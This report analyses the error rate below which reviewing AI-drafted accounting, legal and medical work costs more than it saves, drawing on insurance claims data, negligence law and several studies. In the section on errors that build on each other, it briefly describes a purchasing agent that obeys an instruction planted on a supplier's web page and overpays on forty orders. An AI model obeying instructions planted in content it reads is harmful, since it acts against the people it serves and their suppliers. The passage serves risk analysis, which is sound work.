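# How rare AI errors must be before accounting, legal and medical work can go unreviewed

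## Professional work, its review and its insurance

Accountants, lawyers and physicians now use AI to draft ledger entries, contracts, visit notes and other work. A qualified person usually reviews the output before it reaches a client, patient, court or tax authority. The reviewer's time costs money, and review catches fewer errors as AI makes fewer. Below some error rate, which depends on how much a mistake costs, review costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

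An error rate that is tolerable in one task can be dangerous in another. An AI system that sorts a small company's card payments might file printer cartridges under travel instead of office supplies. Both are deductible business expenses, so the profit and the tax bill stay the same, and anyone who notices can move the entry in a few seconds. An AI system that drafts orders in a clinic might write "daily" for methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. A patient who follows that order can lose the ability to make blood cells, and die. If both systems get 99 items in 100 right, a bookkeeper with 500 card payments a month has five misfiled entries, while a clinic with 500 methotrexate orders has five patients on a dangerous dose.

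Errors within a single task also differ in their consequences. If the sorting system files a golf outing with customers under office supplies, the company deducts an expense that US tax law does not allow and underpays its tax. This is a *material error*, one that would change the outcome for the client or patient if nobody corrected it. The misplaced cartridges are an error, but not a material one. *Unreviewed work* is work that reaches the client, patient, court or tax authority without a qualified person checking that item.

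Accountants, lawyers and doctors now commonly use AI, though surveys measure that use differently. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reported in November that 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. *The State of AI in Accounting & Bookkeeping 2026* (Financial Cents, 2026), a software vendor's survey of 486 accountants and bookkeepers in July and August, found that 78% said their firms used AI, ranging from occasional to firm-wide use. The *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (American Medical Association, 2026) found that 72% of physicians used at least one AI application early in the year. The more widely quoted figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.

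### How the professions check work today

In a US hospital, a physician or other licensed prescriber signs each medication order, a pharmacist usually reviews it before the pharmacy releases the first dose, and a nurse compares the drug, dose and patient at the bedside. Physicians sign their own visit notes, and usually no colleague reads them. Radiologists read and sign for every scan, and many departments have a colleague re-read a small sample of old scans to see how often the two readers disagree. Federal rules require laboratories to re-screen at least 10% of the cervical smears that the first screener called negative. Many laboratories already let software release routine blood results within set limits without human review, so a technologist sees only the results the software holds back.

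Lawyers read some things in full and sample others. A lawyer signs every document that a represented client files in a US federal court, and a careful firm has somebody read the whole brief and look up each case it cites. A junior lawyer and a partner commonly each read a contract. Before trial, the two sides exchange evidence, which in a large lawsuit can involve millions of emails. For more than a decade, US courts have allowed lawyers to train software to sort such collections by relevance. The lawyers then read a random sample of the documents the software rejected to estimate how much it missed. Letters, emails and telephone advice mostly go out on one lawyer's judgment, and often there is no second lawyer to ask. *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers' Professional Liability* (Baker and Swedloff, 2015) puts close to three-quarters of US lawyers in private practice in firms with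 fewer than twenty lawyers, and nearly half of those in solo practice.

Accounting has the most formal layers of review, at least for audits. Junior staff test the client's records, a manager reviews their working papers, and a partner takes responsibility for the opinion that the firm signs. For a company listed on a US exchange, a further reviewer who took no part in the audit must approve the opinion before the firm issues it. Auditors look at only a sample of the client's transactions, however. With a tax return, one person typically prepares it, a second person, if the firm has one, compares it with the client's documents, and the preparer with main responsibility signs it. Bookkeeping gets much lighter review. Software assigns recurring payments to categories by rule, and once a month the bookkeeper reconciles the ledger by comparing it with the bank statement. This exposes missing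 or doubled payments, but not a payment in the wrong category, such as cartridges recorded under travel, because its date and amount are right.

Much professional work never had a second reader, only a qualified author. When an AI system writes the first version, the professional who signs it becomes the reviewer. If she signs without reading, no qualified person has considered the work, although the law generally still holds her responsible for it. Nobody can tell from the signature whether she read it, and firms may not be able to tell from their own records either. In Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*, 35% of professionals at tax and audit firms said they use AI tools their firm has not authorized. Thomson Reuters sells authorized tools to these firms and so has an interest in this finding, but when professionals do use unauthorized tools on client work,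 the firm has no log of what the tool produced or whether anyone checked it.

### Drafting and acting

An AI system *drafts* when its output has no effect until a professional approves it, and *acts* when its output takes effect unless somebody steps in. The methotrexate order is a draft while it waits for a prescriber's signature. Software that posts card payments straight to the ledger is acting. So is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorized in 2018 to check retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and return a result without a clinician reading them.

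Professionals now use AI mostly to draft documents or prepare to draft them. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes an International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms, in which the leading uses were first drafts, meeting notes, legal research and summaries of long documents, each at 73% to 79%. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarize research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% to assist with diagnosis. Accountants are even less likely to use it for the work they sign. Among the AI users whom Financial Cents surveyed, 75% used it to draft client emails and 42% to categorize transactions, but only 9% to prepare tax returns. Just 19% said they trusted its output enough to use it with limited review.

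The line between the two is less clear in practice than in the definition. About 18% of the physicians used AI for translation. A physician who does not speak the patient's language cannot check the translation, so it takes effect as soon as the patient hears it, even with the physician in the room. An AI summary of a patient's chart stays inside the clinic, but its errors can still reach the patient. If the summary omits an allergy and the physician prescribes from it without opening the chart, the physician may sign an order for a drug the patient is allergic to. Work can also be approved without being checked, as when a bookkeeper accepts 200 suggested categories with one click.

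Drafting also differs from acting in timing, because a reviewer can correct a draft before it does any harm but can correct an action only after the system has taken it. Whether that is soon enough depends on the task. A bookkeeper can move a January ledger entry in March, but a dose of medicine can't be taken back once a patient has received it.

### Insurance against professional mistakes

When an uncaught error harms someone, that person may demand compensation. *Professional liability insurance* covers claims that a professional's mistake caused harm. Physicians and lawyers call it malpractice insurance; accountants and most other professionals call it errors-and-omissions insurance. In return for a yearly *premium*, the insurer pays both the claimant's compensation (*indemnity*) and the expense of contesting or settling the claim (*defense costs*), which is mostly fees for lawyers and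 expert witnesses.

The insurer pays only above a set amount and up to a limit. The *deductible* is the first part of each claim, which the professional pays. Larger firms often take a *self-insured retention* instead, an amount the firm must spend on a claim before the insurer begins to pay. The *limit* is the most the insurer will pay, and it can be modest. One insurer told Baker and Swedloff that its small law firms carried $1.5 or $2 million on average. Open Exam Prep's study guide *Professional Liability Insurance* explains that defense costs reduce the limit in many professional policies. On a $1 million policy of this kind, $200,000 in legal fees leaves $800,000 for the claimant. Some professionals, especially solo lawyers, buy no insurance.

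Insurers spend money on defense far more often than on indemnity. The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *2025 medical malpractice annual report* (2025) covers 2,994 claims that closed in Washington State between 2020 and 2024 with a defense or indemnity payment. Insurers and self-insured institutions paid defense costs on 2,754 of these claims and paid a claimant on 1,428, a little under half of the total. Any figure for *claim severity*, the average cost of a claim, therefore depends on whether it includes defense costs and whether it includes claims in which the claimant received nothing. The companion measure, *claim frequency*, is the number of claims per professional, or per task, in a given period.

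An insurer's *loss ratio* is the share of premium it spends on claims. The rest goes to salaries, commissions, taxes, other expenses and profit. Some sources include defense costs in the ratio and others leave them out. With defense costs included, the ratio for medical cover in Washington State was 63.6% in 2024. Defense took 16.4% of premium, leaving about 47 cents of each premium dollar for claimants. Physicians Insurance (2026), a mutual insurer in the same state, gives an industry average of 65% and 88% for itself, both including defense. A single year's ratio needs some caution because much of the money in it is a forecast. Insurers set aside *reserves* for open claims, and when old claims cost less than expected, they lower the reserves, which reduces the losses they report for the current year. The commissioner's latest report shows that Physicians Insurance lowered its reserves by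 $34 million, and the report from two years before shows a reduction of $89 million.

A small law firm's insurance premium is a poor guide to how carefully the firm works. An insurance executive told Baker and Swedloff that insurers have to price firms with fewer than 35 lawyers by area of practice, because looking into each firm would cost too much. Under that method, a ten-lawyer firm that stopped reading its AI drafts would pay the same as a similar firm that read every one, at least until claims came in. The interviews are from around 2013, and insurers may ask more now, but the premium on a small policy still has to cover the cost of asking.

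Most professional insurance is *claims-made*, meaning that the policy in force when a claim arrives pays, even if the mistake happened earlier. Lawyers Mutual's *Claims-Made and Reported Policy*, from an insurer of North Carolina lawyers, requires that the claim be made and reported while a policy or an extended reporting period is active. The work must also have been done on or after the policy's prior acts date, the point in the past from which cover begins. Insurance Journal's *Retroactive Period Serves to Limit Liability Period* (2009) explains why insurers adopted this form. Under the older arrangement, claims could surface long after a policy had expired, which made the risk hard to price, and courts struggled to decide whether the date of the negligence, of its discovery or of the injury determined which policy applied. Under a claims-made policy, a professional who sends out unreviewed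 AI work in 2026 may depend on a policy from 2028, on whatever terms the insurer then offers, including any exclusion for AI.

### One mistake, from the act to the closed claim

Journal of Accountancy's *Malpractice claims in 2021 and future predictions* (2022) describes an ordinary mistake at an accounting firm. The firm had agreed to prepare a client's personal tax return and the returns of his businesses. The partner said the firm would obtain extensions for all of them, but got busy and failed to file the personal one in time. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) charged the client a $20,000 penalty and refused to cancel it. The client then demanded that the firm pay the penalty and interest.

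That demand is the claim, which usually proceeds as follows (the amounts are assumed). The firm reports the demand to its present insurer, even if the missed deadline fell in an earlier policy year. The insurer opens a file, sets a reserve of perhaps $25,000 and has a lawyer assess whether the firm failed in its duty, which the partner's promise makes hard to deny, and how much of the loss the failure caused. The amount is open to argument because an extension gives a US taxpayer more time to file but no more time to pay, so the client might have owed part of the money anyway. The two sides settle for $15,000 after $4,000 in legal fees. If the firm has a $5,000 deductible that applies to both the settlement and the fees, the insurer pays $14,000 and closes the claim. The statistics include the $15,000 of indemnity and $4,000 of defense costs, but not the client's remaining $5,000 or the partner's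 lost hours.

Had the IRS cancelled the penalty, the partner would have made exactly the same mistake and there would have been no claim to count.

People other than the client can also bring claims. In another case from the same column, an employee of a financial institution stole $2 million by misusing a company credit card and altering bank records. The institution claimed on its insurance against employee theft, and that insurer brought a claim against the auditors for failing to notice the theft. Third parties, mainly lenders and guarantors, brought more than half of the audit claims in that insurance program in 2021.

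Medical claims are resolved in much the same way, but they take longer and more often involve a lawsuit. Claimants had filed lawsuits in 63.3% of the Washington claims, yet negotiation settled 64.3% of those that ended in a payment, and mediation, arbitration or a private trial settled another 30.9%. Claims that closed in 2024 had been open for 27.1 months on average, the longest since the state began tracking this in 2008. *Industry Update 2025 Financial Results*, from the MPL Association, the trade body for medical liability insurers, reports that claims closed nationally from 2022 through 2025 took nearly 25% longer than those closed in the four years before. A typical Washington claim that closed in 2024 therefore began in about 2022, and the treatment behind it took place even earlier, when few physicians had generative AI, so few of these claims could involve errors made with it.

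## The error rate below which review costs more than it saves

Suppose a firm's AI system prepares one kind of work over and over, simple tax returns for example, and the firm must decide whether somebody checks each return before it goes out. Let p be the share of returns with a material error. Four other quantities matter:

- c, the *review cost*: what it costs to have a qualified person check one task.
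- d, the *catch rate*: the share of material errors that the reviewer finds and corrects.
- L, the *loss per error*: the average cost of a material error that nobody catches.
- r, the cost of fixing an error that the reviewer has caught.

If nobody checks, the firm spends nothing on review and each return carries an expected loss of pL. If somebody checks every return, the firm pays c each time. A share pd of the returns contains an error that the reviewer catches, at a cost of r each, and a share p(1 − d) contains an error that slips past her, at a cost of L each. The expected cost per return is therefore:

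Without review: pL

With review: c + pdr + p(1 − d)L

Review is cheaper when the lower line is the smaller. Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both leaves c + pdr < pdL, which rearranges to

p > c / (d(L − r))

The right-hand side is the *break-even error rate*, below which checking every return costs more than the errors it prevents.

The break-even error rate depends heavily on how much an uncaught error costs. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a check costs $50 and catches 70% of material errors, and that fixing a caught error costs nothing. If an uncaught error costs $10,000, the break-even rate is 50 / (0.7 × 10,000), or about 1 in 140. If it costs $1 million, the rate is about 1 in 14,000. If it costs $100, review costs more than it saves unless more than 71% of outputs contain a material error, and a firm should not use a system with an error rate that high.

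| Loss per error | d = 0.5 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100% | 71% | 56% |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 180 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 18,000 |

Measured catch rates vary widely, so the estimates below for medicine, law and accounting assume a base rate of 0.7, with bounds of 0.5 and 0.9. The break-even error rate is 1.8 times as high at a catch rate of 0.5 as at 0.9. The loss per error can vary far more, by a factor of thousands between two tasks in the same office.

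The cost of fixing caught errors noticeably raises the break-even rate only when it is a large part of the loss from an error. If each fix costs $200, the break-even rate barely changes for a $10,000 error but doubles from 18% to 36% for a $400 error.

The rule has long been used in forecasting. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites Murphy (1977) for the simplest version, the *cost-loss model*, in which a perfect review saves money whenever p exceeds c/L. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a version for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and allows for errors the reviewer misses. Lonkar also notes that reviewers sometimes change correct output. If a reviewer spoils one correct return in 1,000 and each such mistake costs $10,000, this adds an average of about $10 to the cost of each $50 check.

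### Choosing how much to check

A $50 check is quick. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, includes work that took experts 404 minutes on average to complete and 109 minutes to grade. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the grading time as a stand-in for review time. At an assumed $100 an hour, 109 minutes costs $182, which raises the break-even error rate for a $10,000 error from 1 in 140 to about 1 in 39. Review may also cost more than the reviewer's wage. When reviewers are scarce, time spent on one draft delays all the others, and *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the cost of review.

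The reviewer can also choose how long to look. Lijo models checking as a search in which each minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average when there is one, fixing it takes ten, and an uncaught error takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. The first moments of checking save more time than they take if the error rate exceeds 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Catching 70% of errors takes six minutes, and a fixed check of that length saves time overall only if the error rate exceeds about 1.5%. Between those rates, a brief look is worth the time but the six-minute check isn't.

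In the same model, a worker who always checks for the best length of time lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, whether the AI system gets 5% of its drafts wrong or 30%. As the system improves, she spends less time checking, and the finished work gets no better until the system's error rate falls below 0.85% and she stops checking. The rate stays exactly constant because of Lijo's assumption about how quickly a search stops finding errors, and it drifts with other search patterns.

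This calculation requires knowing the error rate p, and getting p wrong can be harmful. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked financial briefs written by another AI system. The reviewers were told how long checking took and how much damage a missed error did, which put the break-even rate at 4.5%. Those who knew the true error rate mostly followed the formula. At 2%, three in four checked nothing; at 5%, just over half checked every line; and from 10% upward, all of them did. Lijo then told reviewers that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. By the experiment's measures, they saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage.

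In Lijo's model, with the five-minute search above, underestimating the system's reliability wastes less time than overestimating it. A worker who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about seven.

### "As good as a human" is a different standard

People often ask whether an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the person who used to do the work. That question compares unreviewed AI with an unreviewed human, and review does not come into it. Let e be the human's error rate and s the labor cost that the AI system saves on each task. The human's work costs s more and carries an expected loss of eL, while the AI system's carries pL. The AI system is cheaper when pL < eL + s, or

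p < e + s/L

An AI system can therefore be somewhat worse than the person it replaces and still save money, provided the savings in labor cover the cost of the extra errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model both comparisons together. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. They find that small differences in how well a worker spots errors can abruptly change which option she chooses.

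Two invented tasks show how the standards can lead to different conclusions. In both, a review costs $50 and catches 70% of errors. The first task is summarizing a lease, where an error costs $10,000. A paralegal gets 2% of summaries wrong and the AI system gets 2.5% wrong, but using the AI saves $100 of labor per summary. The second task is handling an expense claim, where an error costs $1,000. A clerk gets 1% of claims wrong and the AI system gets 5% wrong, but using the AI saves $20 of labor per claim.

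| Expected cost per task | Lease summary | Expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human, unreviewed | $300 | $30 |
| AI, unreviewed | $250 | $50 |
| AI, reviewed | $125 | $65 |

The AI system's lease summaries need review, even though it does better than the paralegal when neither is reviewed. Its error rate is well above the break-even rate of 0.71%, and leaving its work unchecked wastes $125 a summary. On expense claims, its 5% error rate is below the break-even rate of 7.1%, so checking its work would lose money, but the firm should still give the claims back to the clerk.

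The paralegal's 2% error rate is also above the 0.71% threshold, so the firm should have been reviewing her summaries all along. An AI system that is as accurate as unreviewed human work may therefore still need review, because the human work may have needed it too.

Lijo uses the comparison with humans to calculate how large the loss from an error must be before using the AI system is no longer worthwhile. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got it right. With GPT-4 and some advice on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% got it right. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5 percentage point increase in errors gives 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 on that problem saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes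 to undo.

### The same rule in negligence law

American judges have a formula for deciding when someone should have taken a precaution. Applied to checking work, this formula is the break-even rule. In January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbor reset the mooring lines of a barge, the *Anna C*. The lines gave way, and the barge drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant, who should have been aboard, had left the evening before.

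In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the court had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for the absence of the bargee, the worker who tends the barge. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable if "B is less than L multiplied by P". Hand found that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours.

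If review is the precaution, B is its cost, c. The probability that review prevents a loss is pd, and the amount it then saves is L − r, so Hand's inequality becomes c < pd(L − r), which is again the break-even rule. The catch rate also has a counterpart in the opinion. A bargee could not have stopped the collision, but he would have noticed the leak, and two tugs with pumps were close by. Hand therefore made the owner bear a share of the damage from the sinking but none of the damage from the collision. In the same way, errors that the reviewer would have missed do not count toward the benefit of review.

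L in Hand's formula is the whole loss, whoever bears it, but a firm deciding how much to spend on review may count only its own share. Suppose a $10,000 error costs the client $9,000 and the firm $1,000. The break-even error rate is 1 in 140 if the firm counts the total loss but 1 in 14 if it counts only its own, so a firm that ignores the client's loss stops checking at an error rate ten times too high. Huang and colleagues find a similar gap inside organizations, where workers who bear little of the loss skip checks that their employer would want, even when they judge the error rate correctly.

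A firm that skips a costly review and can prove that the saving outweighed the harm passes Hand's test, but it might still lose before a jury, especially if errors were fairly common. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger (2025) gave 1,046 people short negligence cases that stated the burden, the probability and the loss. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution would have been worth its cost, as Hand's formula implies. But they also gave the probability of harm more weight than the formula does, even when Jaeger told them what the cost-benefit analysis recommended.

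In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Atiq (2026) questions why courts should add up burdens and losses that fall on different people. If an accountant saves $50 on each of 1,000 returns by skipping review, and one client loses $40,000 as a result, the accountant's $50,000 in savings exceeds the loss, but the client may not accept that as a good reason for skipping review.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a routine eye-pressure test for glaucoma, which permanently damaged her sight. The disease affects about one person in 25,000 at that age, and the profession did not test patients so young, but the court reasoned that the test was simple and harmless. If the test cost $5 (an invented figure) and always caught the disease in time, finding one case would cost about $125,000, so testing would save money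 if the loss it prevented was larger than that. *Helling* is unusual, because courts more often accept a medical profession's customary practice as sufficient care, but it shows that following custom can fail as a defense.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

This section has so far treated each error as a separate event, but an AI system that acts without review can also build on its own mistakes. For example, software may file one supplier under the wrong heading and then use that entry as the pattern for every later bill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page once would have placed one bad order.

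They model this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that go unreviewed. Let a be that share, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action when nothing builds on it, which is pL in the terms used above. β measures how strongly errors spread. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Leaving slightly more actions unreviewed saves c for each one and adds h(1 + 2βa) of harm. The two are equal when

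a = (c − h) / (2βh)

and this is the best share to leave unreviewed, as long as it falls between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at 30% of the review cost, the firm should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. With harm at 80% of the review cost, it should leave only 8%.

When errors spread, the error rate at which all review can stop is divided by 1 + 2β. Suppose a review costs $50, the loss is $10,000 and, as in this model, the reviewer catches every error. If errors did not spread, review would cost more than it saves below an error rate of 0.5%. With β at 1.5, it is still cheapest to review two-thirds of the actions at an error rate of 0.25%, and reviewing none becomes cheapest only at 0.125%. Darapaneni and colleagues write that full autonomy does not pay when errors spread, but by their own formula it does pay once h is at or below c / (1 + 2β).

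Nobody has measured β, so the model gives a direction more than a number. It also treats all actions as interchangeable, but a bookkeeper would do better to check the entries that later work relies on, such as opening balances and the rules for recurring payments, than to check the same number at random. Some actions need a human whatever the model's result. The book's example is Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects on a person.

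### Where averages mislead

The break-even rule uses an average error rate and an average loss, and either can hide the errors that matter. Lonkar proves that a system can have a better overall score than another and still do worse on the one critical item. For example, software that reads bank statements might get every name, date and description right but drop the minus signs. Its high average accuracy would then be a poor guide to whether anyone should rely on the balances.

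The break-even rate is based on average losses, so it is a safe guide only if whoever pays can also absorb a bad year. Suppose a firm does 2,000 tasks a year, one in 20,000 contains an error that costs $1 million, and a review costs $50 and catches 70% of errors. The error rate is below the break-even rate of 1 in 14,000, and dropping review saves the firm $30,000 a year on average. But it also raises the chance of at least one $1 million loss in a year from 3% to 9.5%. A firm with $500,000 in the bank and no insurance would be unwise to drop review. Insurance would help, but only up to the policy's limit, and losses that affect many clients at once are harder to insure.

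Irreversible harm also affects other terms in the formula. The cost of fixing an error, r, assumes the error can be fixed. When an AI system acts instead of drafting, the catch rate should include only errors that a reviewer finds in time, so an overdose discovered after the patient has taken it doesn't count. Irreversible harm also makes it dangerous to learn the error rate by suspending review. A bookkeeper can stop checking transaction categories for a month and correct any mistakes afterward, but a clinic that did the same with drug orders could harm patients before it found the errors.

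The most common reason an average error rate misleads is that errors cluster in hard cases. Suppose an AI system prepares 1,000 tax returns and makes five material errors, each costing $10,000. If review costs $50 per return and catches 70% of errors, the 0.5% error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.71%, and reviewing every return would cost $50,000 to save $35,000. But if 100 of the clients have foreign income and four of the five errors are in their returns, the error rate among those clients is 4%. Reviewing only their returns would cost $5,000 and save $28,000, which is better than reviewing all the returns or none.

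If the firm has too few reviewers even for that, it should review the returns in order of expected saving, pd(L − r) − c, from highest to lowest. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves a version of this result and shows that each additional review is worth no more than the one before. A return with a small chance of a very large error can rank above one that probably contains a small error.

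Selective review requires a way to tell which cases are hard. Some signs, such as foreign income, are visible before anyone starts work. The AI system's stated confidence is another possible signal. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested it on six kinds of financial document work with four AI models. When the models did not state their confidence, a reviewer who wanted to keep remaining errors under 1% had to read everything. When they had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the reviewer could skip about half of the output, and errors stayed under 1% in 17 of 20 setups.

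The models' confidence was a much weaker signal of accuracy on some tasks than on others. When they summarized real company filings, it separated right statements from wrong ones barely better than chance. For that kind of work, a firm has to pick out the hard cases by some feature of the documents themselves, or review all of the work.

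## Estimating the cost of an error from claims and premiums

A firm knows what it pays a reviewer, but it rarely learns what an uncaught error cost, because the client bears much of the loss and may never trace it to the mistake. Insurers keep the best records of such losses, which can be turned into a figure for the break-even rule in two ways. The *claims route* uses individual claims to estimate the loss per error. The *premium route* uses the price of a policy to estimate the loss per task, averaged over tasks with and without errors.

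### The claims route

Loss per error = chance that an error leads to a claim × average cost of a claim, including defense

Suppose 4% of a profession's material errors lead to a claim and the average claim costs $80,000 (both figures are invented). The average loss per error is then $3,200. If a $50 review catches 70% of errors, it breaks even at an error rate of about 1 in 45.

The claim rate and the cost per claim have to cover the same set of claims. In the Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *Legal Malpractice Report* (2023), two-thirds of claims closed without payment, but insurers still spent an average of $12,186 per unpaid claim. Indemnity and expenses together averaged about $207,000 per paid claim and $77,000 across all claims. If the 4% includes unpaid claims, it should be multiplied by $77,000, since using $207,000 would nearly triple the estimate.

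The chance that an error leads to a claim is much harder to find, because somebody has to find errors without relying on claims and then check which ones led to claims. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) did this in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* by matching the medical records of a random sample of about 31,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the rate was 1.53%, with a confidence interval from zero to 3.2%, so even a study of this size leaves the loss per error very uncertain.

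Dividing all claims by all errors, without matching them, can overstate how often an error leads to a claim. In New York, this method would have given 3,570 claims for an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries, or 13%, more than eight times the matched rate. The figure is too high because most of the claims in the sample concerned care that did not meet the study's definition of negligent injury.

### The premium route

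Insured loss per task = annual premium × loss ratio ÷ tasks per year

In an example from Werner and Modlin's *Basic Ratemaking* (2016), a textbook for actuaries, 5% of insured units have a claim each year and the average claim costs $3,000, so the expected loss is $150 a unit. The average premium is $200, which makes the loss ratio 75%. Someone who knows the premium and the loss ratio can multiply them to get the same $150, without knowing how often claims occur or how much they cost.

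A hypothetical lawyer pays $6,000 a year for insurance and handles 300 matters (separate jobs for clients). If the insurer spends 60% of premium on claims, her insured losses are $3,600 a year, or $12 a matter. The 60% should include defense costs, which Missouri's published ratio leaves out. Over ten years, insurers there spent another 41 cents on expenses for every dollar of indemnity, so using the published ratio alone would understate insured losses by nearly 30%.

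The $12 is a loss per matter, and the break-even rule asks for a loss per error. Dividing by the share of matters that go out with an error would convert one to the other, but few firms know that share. A rearrangement of the rule avoids the problem. Let m be the insured loss per task today, while somebody reviews the work, and suppose that stopping review would multiply it by k. Stopping adds (k − 1)m to losses and saves the review cost, c, so it pays only while

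k < 1 + c/m

With m at $12 and c at $50, the limit is 1 + 50/12, or about 5.2. The lawyer can stop reviewing as long as her insured losses stay below about 5.2 times their present level. Nobody has observed the loss from unreviewed work, but this multiple shows how much higher than today's loss it would have to be to justify review. The multiple is not a standard actuarial measure.

The catch rate gives a first guess at k. If the lawyer now has every matter reviewed and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, stopping review multiplies losses by 1/(1 − d), assuming that the quality of the drafts stays the same and fixing a caught error costs nothing. At a catch rate of 0.7, insured losses rise by $28 a matter, from $12 to $40, which is less than the $50 she saves by stopping review. At 0.9, they rise by $108, to $120, which is more than she saves. The increase equals the saving at a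 catch rate of about 0.81. If she also switches from human drafts to AI drafts and the catch rate is 0.7, the AI drafts can contain up to 55% more material errors than the human drafts before the saving disappears.

### A version in use since 2000

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, includes the cost of malpractice insurance in what it pays physicians for each service. The American Medical Association's *Professional Liability Insurance Component* describes how Medicare spreads yearly premiums over thousands of services. Medicare compares each specialty's average premium with the average for all specialties, weights the results by each specialty's share of the service to get a risk index, and multiplies that index by a measure of the physician's work. In the association's example, family physicians perform 20% of one type of procedure, dermatologists 50% and plastic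 surgeons 30%, which gives the procedure a risk index of 1.53, or 53% above average. Medicare doesn't need a loss ratio because it is paying for the premium itself.

A commission that advises Congress recommended basing the figures on actual claims for each procedure. Medicare declined because no such data were available and because a claim that follows several services cannot be assigned to one of them. The same problem arises in law and accounting, where a single claim may concern a year of advice.

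Medicare's weights account for differences in average losses between types of work, which simple division ignores. Suppose that 30 of the lawyer's 300 matters are large property sales that account for half of her insured losses. Those matters cost $60 each and the rest less than $7. The multiple is then 1.8 for the property sales and 8.5 for everything else, so an office-wide figure of 5.2 is too high for the property sales and too low for the rest.

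Even a careful allocation of malpractice costs can change when its inputs are updated. Acumen's *Interim Report on the Malpractice Relative Value Units* (2017), written for the agency that runs Medicare, modeled an update that replaced premiums from 2011 and 2012 with premiums from 2014 and 2015 and changed some other inputs. The malpractice cost assigned to cardiology fell by 25%, and the cost assigned to podiatry rose by 17%. The risk to patients probably did not change that much in three years.

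### Biases and their direction

Insurance records omit some losses and include others unrelated to errors. The table shows whether each bias raises or lowers an estimate. Private loss here includes insurers' payments because professionals fund them through premiums.

| Source of bias | Estimate of private loss | Estimate of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors nobody notices | Little effect | Too low |
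| People who cannot sue | Little effect | Too low |
| Claims without error | Premium route too high, claims route too low | Same |
| Deductibles | Too low | Too low |
| Policy limits | Slightly too low | Too low |
| Uninsured professionals | None for an insured firm | Too low |
| Delay | Too low while claim costs rise | Too low while claim costs rise |
| Pricing cycles | Either way | Either way |

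Errors that nobody notices can still harm clients, even though the professional pays nothing for them. Localio and colleagues found roughly one claim for every 65 negligent injuries, so the other 64 patients do not appear in any insurer's figures. Some clients know about an error but cannot sue in practice. A client who has lost $3,000 will not find a lawyer willing to spend $20,000 on the case, and others discover the mistake after the legal deadline. If clients bear $2 of loss for every $1 that the insurer pays, the lawyer's $12 a matter becomes $36 in total. If review catches 70% of errors, stopping it then saves $50 but adds $84 of loss, although it would look like a gain if she counted only insured losses.

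Claims without error make the premium route's estimate too high and the claims route's too low. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), physicians read 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged that 37% involved no error, though they considered nearly a quarter of their decisions close calls. The claims without error made up 13% to 16% of total costs. Review would not prevent such claims. If they account for 16% of the lawyer's $12 premium, about $2 would stay the same whatever she did, and her multiple for the remainder would be 6.0 instead of 5.2. In the claims route, claims without error lower the average cost, and claims that did involve an error cost about a third more than that average.

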